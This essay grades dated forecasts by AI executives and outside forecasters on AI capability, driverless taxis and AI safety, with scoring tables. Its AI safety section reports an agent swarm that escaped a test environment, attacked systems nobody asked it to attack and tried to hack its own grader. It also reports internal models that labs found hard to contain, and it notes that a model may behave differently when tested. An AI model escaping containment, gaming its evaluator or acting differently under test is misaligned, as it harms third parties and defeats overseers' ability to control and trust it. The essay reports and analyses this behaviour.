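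The announcement credits the forecast to Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but the essay said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Five months later, the announcement, which is the version most people would read, presented that possibility as an expectation. The submission also stated without hedging that "powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which means by 20 January 2029.

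Anthropic defined powerful AI more carefully than most companies define AGI. A system must have four properties:

- **Intellect.** It must match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. Nobody awards a Nobel Prize in mathematics, but AI has clearly reached that level there. Biology is harder to judge, since ideas need months of experiments before anyone knows whether they were good.
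- **Digital work.** It must be able to use every interface available to a person working at a computer. This is close to being true. According to Fortune, OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through a user's accounts.
- **Long tasks.** It must work autonomously for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when necessary. This is the clearest gap. An employee who asks a question is still working autonomously, but OpenAI's researchers often had to intervene in tasks of less than a day, and none of Anthropic's measured research was fully autonomous in August 2026.
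- **The physical world.** It must be able to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. The definition does not say how well. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes with a simulated robot.

The same system must have all four properties, so one that excels at mathematics but cannot run a week-long project does not qualify. The forecast runs until about the end of March 2027, but it will probably be wrong if "autonomously" means without correction. Anthropic's next model is unlikely to make it come true, because the company has postponed the start of that model's main training until January. A system that met the definition in time would almost certainly have to exist already, perhaps as an unreleased model that outsiders cannot test.

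In October 2025, Redwood Research worried that Anthropic would be slow to admit it if its forecast of powerful AI was wrong, and hoped that the company would revise the forecast during 2026 if necessary. Anthropic's language has become looser. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, January 2026) reported that Amodei strongly believed in a timescale of "a year or two". On an undated page, Anthropic now expects powerful AI "in the next few years" and defines it as surpassing Nobel Prize winners in "many fields", where the 2025 definition had "most disciplines". Neither change amounts to an admission that the earlier date was wrong.

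### Musk's dates and Hassabis's

Musk's dates for superhuman AI have moved both later and earlier. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in under five years. In 2022 he thought AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and in March 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. At Davos in January 2026 he said this might happen by the end of 2026 and would happen no later than 2027.

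"Smarter than any human" is hard to test because AI's abilities are so uneven. Claude solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, while the best models still did worse than radiologists on a set of hard scans. The phrase most naturally means that AI would beat the best people at nearly every kind of intellectual work, and by that standard both of Musk's forecasts for 2025 were wrong.

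Two critics, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), tried to make Musk commit to a more precise version of his forecast for 2029. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, they proposed five tests. AI would have to explain what happens in a film and why, answer questions about a novel's meaning, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and convert any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. Passing three would count as AGI. Marcus first offered to bet $100,000, others raised the stake to $500,000, and Musk did not reply.

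These tests make the forecast much easier to score, but only the kitchen test requires a body, so AI could pass without being able to do most physical work. The formal version of Claude's paper is evidence of progress on the last test, but it covers only one proof, and the test requires AI to handle any proof in the literature. Musk's 2029 date looks much better today than it did to the critics, who thought the gap between the AI of 2022 and humanlike intelligence was "giant".

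Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has usually given longer timelines. In March 2025 he expected AI with the full range of human abilities between 2030 and 2035. In January 2026 he gave a 50% chance of it by the end of the decade. It is too early to tell whether his forecasts are more accurate. The 50% forecast will reveal little about his accuracy by itself, because its Brier score will be 0.25 whether or not such AI arrives by then.

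Altman has declared one milestone already reached. Fortune (2026) quotes him in July 2026 as saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity," a term the magazine explains as the point at which AI surpasses humans. A year earlier, he wrote in an essay that "the takeoff has started". Neither remark came with a test, so no one could have shown he was wrong if he had said the same thing a year earlier or later.

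### Warnings and promised solutions

Forecasts about safety come in two kinds. Some predict a danger, and others predict that researchers will learn to control it.

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Kind | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A "substantial risk" in two to three years that AI could supply all the missing knowledge for biological attacks, without guardrails | Danger | Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards as a precaution | Cannot be scored (no probability, condition untested) |
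| September 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | In 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned agents could be able to take over the internet | Danger | Deadline in September 2027 | Cannot be scored ("could") |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence in four years | Solution | Unsolved, and the team no longer exists | Still open |
| April 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Interpretability can reliably detect most model problems by 2027 | Solution | Deadline ahead | Cannot be scored (a goal) |
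| April 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Interpretability becomes a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years | Solution | Deadline ahead | Still open |

### The warning about biological attacks

Before the 2023 Senate hearing, Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether AI could help someone cause harm with biology. Amodei testified that some steps require expertise that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and that AI at the time could supply some of it, "but incompletely and unreliably". He extended the trend by two to three years and saw a substantial risk that AI could supply the rest unless developers added guardrails.

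The window closed in July 2026. "Substantial risk" could mean 20% or 60%. The warning's meaning also depends on the condition about guardrails, which appears in the written testimony but not in the spoken passage quoted in Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. Leaving out the condition changes the warning from one about what an unprotected model could do to one about what attackers could get from the AI they can actually use.

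The best-known evidence that Amodei was right came in May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. Extra AI systems monitor conversations and block a narrow class of dangerous biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological information. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it without those safeguards.

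Anthropic's rules make this weaker evidence than it seems. They require the stricter protections when a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and also when the company has not established that the model is far enough below that level. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the protections, and that it might remove them if further tests were reassuring. It also wanted to practise using them before they became necessary. Its accompanying report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), says that the company began its preparations in anticipation of later models.

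Activating protections whenever a model might have crossed the threshold is useful, but it means that each activation is only modest evidence that the model has crossed it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose also that Anthropic would certainly activate the protections if the model had crossed it, and would activate them half the time if the model had not. Learning that Anthropic activated them should then raise the estimate from 30% to 46% (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5)).

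The activation confirms part of the warning, because Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for these protections, as it had for its previous model three months earlier. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, also without definite proof that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. By about the start of Amodei's window, then, two companies could no longer rule out the danger. Both had some interest in appearing careful, though the protections also cost them money and sometimes block harmless questions.

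The absence of a large AI-assisted attack is weak evidence against the warning. Very few people want to commit one, and the guardrails may have stopped some of them. A warning can also look wrong because developers acted on it and prevented the harm. A better test would give novices harmless tasks that require similar skills, and compare those who have a model without safeguards with those who have only the internet.

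The guardrail condition may also fail for some models. Anthropic reported in its White House submission that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the intent was clearly malicious. The company did not consider R1 capable enough to be a direct threat to national security, but a much stronger model released in the same way would be.

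Amodei also mentioned cyberattacks in his testimony. The evidence here is stronger because researchers can safely test hacking on computers they own. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" hacking ability and restricted where staff could run it. Anthropic had already restricted access to its Mythos model in April for a similar reason. Amodei had said only that AI "could" be open to large-scale misuse in this field, so the forecast can't be judged right or wrong, but his concern was well timed.

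Amodei was less accurate about the order in which the dangers would appear. The testimony classed the difficulty of controlling autonomous AI as a long-term risk that would come after the medium-term risks of the next two to three years. But in July 2026, still within the medium-term period, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

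### Four years to align superintelligence

OpenAI set the boldest deadline for a safety solution. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team that would try, within four years, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI far more capable than people to do what people want. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. It said it was optimistic but that success was not guaranteed, so the goal was also a weak forecast.

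The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use many copies of it to do the rest of the work. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, after ten months. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

The forecast's deadline is July 2027, so it has not yet failed, but it very probably will. In September 2026 OpenAI admitted that it had not yet found a safe way to fully automate the building of better AI while keeping that AI aligned. It also said that it could not assume safety work would keep pace with capability, and that more capable systems may be harder to monitor.

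OpenAI's own planned dates support the same conclusion. The company still hopes to use an automated researcher for alignment work, but does not expect a full one until March 2028, eight months after the superalignment team's deadline. If the automated researcher arrived on schedule and solved the remaining problems within a month, the stretch factor would be about 1.2. A less capable system might be enough for alignment, and OpenAI's automated intern may already be helping, but the original timetable left years for the automated researchers to work.

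It would be unfair to blame the probable miss only on the difficulty of the problem. A forecast that an organisation will solve a problem in four years assumes that it will keep working on it for that long. The organisation that made this forecast stopped supporting the work it depended on, as Ford did with its driverless car.

### A brain scan for AI

Amodei's deadline concerns the narrower problem of working out what an AI model is computing. Engineers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the result is billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares looking for deception by talking to a model with looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Interpretability researchers study the computation itself, so that they can find a problem even if the model's answers seem fine.

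By April 2025, when Amodei wrote the essay, Anthropic had identified over 30 million "features", patterns that stand for concepts, in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so this was perhaps 3% of the total. In one exercise, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools.

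Anthropic set 2027 as a target, rather than a prediction, for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems." Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035.

The word "reliably" also covers two requirements, that a scan find most dangerous flaws and that it raise few false alarms. Suppose a scan flags 90% of models that have a dangerous flaw and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. If 20 of 1,000 models have such a flaw, the scan will correctly flag 18 models and wrongly flag 49, so only about a quarter of the flagged models will have one. A fair test would therefore need to include many models without hidden flaws. It would also need flaws that arose by accident during training, because flaws that researchers plant may be easier to find.

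### Doubts and delays in late 2026

Recent news suggests neither safety goal is close. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had found those models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

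Six days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out rules for slowing AI development and announced some voluntary steps by Anthropic. One was to delay its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage saying that Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

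This evidence, like the safeguards of 2025, needs careful interpretation. A company may delay a model because safety research is going badly, or because it has raised its standards while the research is going well. Employees who talk to journalists may not be typical of their colleagues. But a company that could reliably find most of a model's problems, or had solved the core of alignment, would have much less reason to postpone training to improve alignment.

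The delay will not give safety researchers much extra time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated from a model that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and other companies have not stopped. A delay may also shift computing power to other models. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power used for that class of models fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of what was freed went to other models.

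In September, Amodei also wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" if companies used the time to work on alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a greatly reduced risk could still be serious. Nobody can test either claim unless the slowdown happens.

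### Have forecasts of capability done better?

Four of the lab leaders' capability forecasts above have reached their deadlines. Two came true, and two, both Musk's, were wrong. Their record on safety can't yet be compared with this, because no forecast that researchers would solve a safety problem has reached its deadline, and the warnings of danger are too hedged to count as right or wrong.

If OpenAI's superalignment goal and Anthropic's interpretability goal both clearly fail in 2027, and a grader counts both as forecasts, two of the four capability forecasts will have come true and neither of the two safety forecasts. That would not establish that lab leaders forecast capability better than safety, because two successes distributed at random among the six forecasts would both be about capability 40% of the time (4/6 × 3/5). Musk's two failures probably also share a cause, which makes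 the effective sample even smaller.

A better reason to expect promised safety solutions to arrive late is that they are harder to demonstrate than capabilities. One correct proof shows that AI can do original mathematics, even if it gets many other proofs wrong. But a single success can't show that researchers have aligned superintelligence, because the system must behave well in situations nobody has tried and may behave differently when it detects a test. Warnings of danger are easier to confirm, since one serious escape from a test environment shows that AI is capable of it.

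Not every lab leader has been optimistic about safety. In his interpretability essay, Amodei suggested that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, but that reliable tools for examining a model's internals would probably take until the 2030s. He was warning that capability might come first, and so far he has been right about the order.

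## Did other forecasters do better than executives?

Two of the lab leaders' four capability forecasts were right, but that record is hard to judge without knowing how other people did on similar questions. Sceptics, professional forecasters, AI researchers and writers of annual reviews have also made forecasts about AI with specific dates. One sceptic forecast the spread of driverless taxis much better than car executives did. But in 2022, people with excellent forecasting records gave AI almost no chance of a mathematical feat that it achieved three years later.

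### A sceptic's dates for driverless cars

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, published forecasts with dates attached about cars, AI and spaceflight on 1 January 2018. He promised to grade them every January until 2050. Brooks has run robot companies for much of his career, so he is an executive too, but he was not selling driverless cars.

Most of Brooks's forecasts are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they are wrong only if it happens sooner. For example, he wrote that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share was under 8.5% in 2025, so the forecast is almost certainly right, even though he now says he was far too optimistic.

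His dates for driverless taxis were more impressive. He expected them in ten major American cities no earlier than 2025. Waymo had reached five by the end of 2025, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). It was in 14 by November 2026. He had also expected people to drive the same cars when they were not in use as taxis, which has not happened.

Brooks also tracks 20 forecasts that executives made about self-driving cars. Eighteen had deadlines up to 2025, and by his grading none of them had come true even by January 2026. Brooks (2021) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* that he took the list from a web page as it stood in March 2017, so he did not pick out the failures afterwards. But anyone who always answered "not by then" would have been right about all 18.

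Brooks's forecast about driverless taxis is a harder test of his scepticism, because a similar service now exists. He wrote that no major city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the end of 2024 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", he conceded, "8 years earlier than I predicted". He still does not count it, because remote staff help the cars and companies had promised cars that would not need help.

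This help mattered during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at some of the dark traffic lights. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. However, the cars needed help about once every 200 miles, according to California's data for the third quarter of 2026, whereas Brooks wrote that they were believed to need it every few miles. A grader who counts Waymo's taxis as driverless when scoring executives should do the same for Brooks. By that standard his forecast was wrong, because the service arrived in less than half the time he had thought necessary.

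He may be making a similar mistake about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that the success of self-driving cars in America depended only on Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, and that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". Tesla began driverless rides that month, but its fleet is still small and his forecast runs until the end of 2035.

### Brooks on AI

In 2018 Brooks forecast that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody would already have published papers about it. He counts large language models as a success because they became famous at the right time and the key paper dates from 2017. But they are a form of deep learning, as his own description of how they work shows, so he was right about when a breakthrough would come but wrong that it would be something other than deep learning.

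Brooks also failed to recognise the breakthrough when he saw an early version. In January 2021 he called GPT-3, the language model that ChatGPT developed from, one of the year's "overhyped stupidities".

Brooks's forecasts about robots have held up better. He wrote that robots able to give elderly people several kinds of physical help, such as getting them out of bed and washing them, would come no earlier than 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) declares this forecast correct 18 months early, along with six others whose dates had not arrived. He is probably right about the robots, but none of the seven should count toward his success rate until its date arrives.

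### Superforecasters and the mathematics olympiad

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, including experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and "superforecasters", who had records of unusually accurate predictions. They made forecasts and tried to persuade one another between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

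By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned how well AI would do on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
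| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and within a year it was settling famous open problems. On the olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% has a score of 0.84, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% (lower is better).

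These four misses are not independent. Language models improved much faster than most people expected, and anyone who didn't foresee that would have done badly on every question in the table. The forecasters were also unlucky in their timing, since ChatGPT came out about a month after the tournament ended.

The same people were too optimistic about clean energy, so general pessimism about technology does not explain the result. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

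Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the formula either, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

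AI researchers have also moved their forecasts earlier. Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In their 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the survey a year later, which 2,778 researchers answered, the date was 2047. The 13-year shift suggests that the researchers thought their earlier estimates were too late, but it doesn't show that the new date is right.

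The wording of the question affected the forecasts even more than the year of the survey did. When the 2023 survey asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Researchers may know a lot about AI without having a consistent view of when it will replace human work.

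Surveys of different people at different times also make it hard to tell whether individuals learn from their mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute has planned a panel to question the same experts repeatedly about AI progress. That would show whether those who underestimated AI in 2022 have since corrected too little or too much.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who followed AI closely did much better than executives over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people predicted AI's scores at the end of 2025. Most worked or studied in AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

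| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% with a new model | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, small software repairs | 55%, then 71.7% with a new model | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

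The forecasts for mathematics and software were close, but even this group, which expected very fast progress, underestimated progress in hacking and computer use. Its largest error was on revenue. The survey's starting revenue figure was a few months old, which explains some but not most of the error. With an up-to-date figure of $6.4 billion, people who expected revenue to triple would still have forecast only about $19 billion.

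The group also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and similar risks from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Amodei's 2023 warning about biological attacks was too vague to compare with this forecast.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer record. Each edition ends with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months, which the report grades a year later. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% counting only the hits, or 67% if partial successes count in full. The report is grading its own forecasts, but it publishes a reason for every verdict.

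They did best on what AI companies would do and worst on investment and geopolitics, though those two topics had only four graded forecasts each. Many of the misses were errors of timing. In 2023, for example, the authors forecast that within a year someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. This happened later than forecast, so the verdict would be "late".

A 48% success rate doesn't show that these authors are better or worse forecasters than executives. They deliberately choose unusual events, such as a particular company deal falling through, and give no probabilities. An executive with the same skill could score 90% by making safer forecasts.

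### How close was AI 2027?

Some outsiders have expected AI to advance faster than it did. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which AI automates coding and then research, leading to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median dates were later.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared events with the group's scenario and put the overall pace at about 65% of the forecast. At that pace, events would take about 1.5 times as long as in the scenario (1/0.65). One of the largest errors was in the forecast for SWE-bench Verified, where the group expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 and the best model got 74.5%. The forecast for OpenAI's revenue was slightly too low.

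The 65% figure depends on how the group combined its results. Seven of the 15 forecasts were about computing power, so the group averaged within each category first to keep those seven from dominating. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%. One of the lowest results, for how much AI speeds up AI research, was low mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the starting point. One of them explained this in a reply to criticism on the blog Second Thoughts.

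By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Some of that rise may be because the new grading left out the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, on which progress had been slow. Lifland and his colleagues also admitted two clear misses. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described, and a survey showed no growth in the share of the public naming AI as a leading concern.

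In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this would put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

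METR is uncertain about its estimate and would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. But if METR is right, a group that many people considered extreme forecast progress too early on several measures in 2025 and too late on the most important one in 2026.

### What better long-range forecasters had in common

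Few of these records cover more than eight years. The programmer Dan Luu studied longer ones by grading old predictions from people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and found that none did well. Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time when Luu checked the list his supporters had used to claim 86%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, and Patrick Dixon had the highest score, 10%.

The futurists tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to every subject without learning much about the subject. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. The actual rate in the United States was about 0.2 years per year. Poor forecasters also rarely examined their mistakes seriously, so they kept using methods that had failed.

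Luu then looked at some people known for better predictions. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mainly by betting against other people's rash forecasts. That method is good for winning bets, but it seldom shows what will happen. Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other early leaders of Microsoft were very good at seeing which technologies would matter, although their dates were too vague to score.

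Luu chose this second group from memory, so he may have remembered people because their forecasts came true. Still, the Microsoft leaders show that executives are not always poor forecasters. They and Yegge knew their fields in depth and had information that outsiders lacked. This seems to have helped them more in judging what would become important than in judging when.

### Who was closer on the same question?

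Most of these records can't be compared directly with those of executives. Forecasters in the tournament predicted test scores, for instance, while most of the failed executive forecasts were about products in ordinary use. In a few cases, though, an executive and an outsider addressed nearly the same question.

In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence forecasts for 2025 as correct, including that AGI would not arrive that year. Ryan Greenblatt's estimates for AI-written code were more cautious than Amodei's. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that Anthropic's date for "powerful AI" will probably prove too early.

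| Question | Executive or company | Other forecaster | Outcome by December 2026 | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public driverless taxis | General Motors: 2019 | Brooks: 2021 or 2022 at the earliest | Phoenix area, 2020 | About equal |
| Driverless taxis become widespread | John Zimmer, Lyft: most Lyft rides by 2021 | Brooks: ten cities in 2025 at the earliest | More than ten cities, but a small share of rides | Brooks |
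| Driverless taxis without fixed stops in a dense city | General Motors: 2019 | Brooks: 2032 at the earliest | San Francisco, by the end of 2024 | General Motors |
| AI writes 90% of Anthropic's code | Amodei: September 2025 | Greenblatt: December 2025 to June 2026 | Probably by May 2026 | Greenblatt |
| AI smarter than any human in 2025 | Musk: probably | Marcus: no AGI | Not achieved | Marcus |
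| "Powerful AI" by early 2027 | Anthropic: expected | Redwood Research: unlikely | Deadline ahead | Still open |
| AGI by about 2030 | Musk: most likely by 2029 | Superforecasters: 1%; experts: 9% | Deadline ahead | Still open |

The first row has two dates for Brooks because his 2021 scorecard lists 2022 and his 2026 scorecard lists 2021, presumably through a copying error. The third row is generous to General Motors because it uses the company's date as a forecast for the whole industry and leaves out its promise of a launch "at scale". On that basis, General Motors' forecast was five years too early and Brooks's was about eight years too late.

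Outsiders were closer than executives in three of the five settled cases, but in two of those they had the advantage of forecasting later. Greenblatt published his estimate in October 2025, after Amodei's deadline had passed, and Marcus made his forecast for 2025 months after Musk did. Only Brooks and the car executives forecast at roughly the same time, with similar evidence. Brooks was much better on how far driverless taxis would spread, but worse on how soon a city would have one that could pick people up almost anywhere.

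Only some of the evidence fits the general contrast that executives are too early on deployment and outsiders too late on capability. The car executives and the 2022 tournament fit it well. But the tournament's forecasters also expected clean energy to be deployed sooner than it was, and the 421 people who forecast 2025 greatly underestimated AI revenue, which depends on use as well as ability. Musk also predicted capabilities too early, and so did *AI 2027* at first.

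Greenblatt was right to expect AI to take longer to write most of Anthropic's code, but Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that he greatly underestimated what AI could do in software engineering. He had expected AI to manage tasks about four times as long when the results were easy to check as it could on a standard set of tasks, but the actual ratio was about 20.

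The last row of the table offers the clearest future test, because Musk and the tournament's forecasters gave their views within months of each other in 2022. The tournament's question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, an odd but clear criterion. Assuming Musk's "most likely" meant 60%, his Brier score will be 0.16 and the superforecasters' 0.98 if AGI arrives in time and Bostrom says so. If AGI does not arrive in time, Musk will score 0.36 and the superforecasters almost zero.

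## What pattern do the scores show, and what explains it?

Only four of the 26 settled forecasts by executives, their companies and Hinton came true on time. In the other 22, the forecaster expected more automation than had happened by the deadline. The table combines the verdicts on 61 forecasts.

| Grouped by | Category | On time | Late | Wrong | Still open | Cannot be scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
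| Work | Driving | 2 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Work | Medicine | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Work | Content moderation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Work | Programming | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Work | Office and customer service | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Work | General AI ability | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Work | AI safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Claim | Capability | 2 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Claim | Deployment | 2 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
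| Claim | Displacement | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claim | Danger or safety solution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| All | All forecasts | 4 | 3 | 19 | 19 | 16 |

Each forecast counts once, under the verdict that fits it best. Where two readings of a forecast led to different verdicts, the count uses the reading closer to what the forecaster said, so General Motors' forecast about driverless taxis and Hinton's claim about reading scans both count as "wrong". Suleyman's forecast about office tasks counts as deployment. The table leaves out Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, which was not a forecast, and outside forecasters such as Brooks.

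The success rate of 15% is slightly too high because it includes forecasts that came true early but not those still pending. Two of the successes, Waymo's new cities and Altman's novel insights, came true before their deadline of 31 December 2026. Mawakana's forecast of a million weekly trips and Musk's of hundreds of thousands of robotaxis have the same deadline and will very probably fail, which would make the score 4 out of 28, or 14%.

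Musk also made 12 of the 26 settled forecasts, and only one of his was on time. Of the 14 forecasts made by others, three were on time.

Executives' dates were probably too early, but the evidence is weaker than 22 misses out of 26 suggests, because the forecasts are not independent. If each forecaster had named the date by which success was as likely as not, about half of the forecasts would have been on time. The chance of four or fewer successes out of 26 would then be about one in 3,700 if the forecasts were independent. If each of the 12 forecasters is counted only once, three mostly succeeded and nine mostly failed, and the chance of three or fewer mostly succeeding is about 7%.

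### Planning from the inside

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people tend to treat each problem as unique, forecasting a project from its own plan (the inside view) and neglecting how similar projects turned out (the outside view).

A plan mostly describes how things will go right. Suppose a driverless taxi service needs five things by a certain date, such as finished software, a permit and a depot, and each is 80% likely to be ready. An executive who checks them one at a time will find that each will probably be ready, but if they are independent, the chance that all five will be ready is only 33% (0.8⁵).

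People make this kind of mistake even when they have no investors to impress. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes a study of psychology students who predicted how long their theses would take. The students needed 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, which is a stretch factor of about 1.7. Companies do worse when they build something new. A study of 44 chemical plants that used pioneering processes found that the plants cost more than twice the first estimates. Forecasts for ordinary plants are more accurate because companies build them more often.

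If executives take the inside view, their dates should therefore be too early, especially for things nobody has done before. The table fits this well. Waymo's successful forecast also fits, because the company had already opened in several cities when it said it would open in more.

The usual remedy is to start from the record of similar projects. Britain's Department for Transport has recommended adding 15% to the estimated cost of a road and 40% to that of a railway to get an even chance of staying within budget. Finding similar cases is harder for a new technology. A forecast based on the slow progress of earlier AI would have been about right for driverless cars but far too pessimistic about the mathematics olympiad.

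### Too sure of the date

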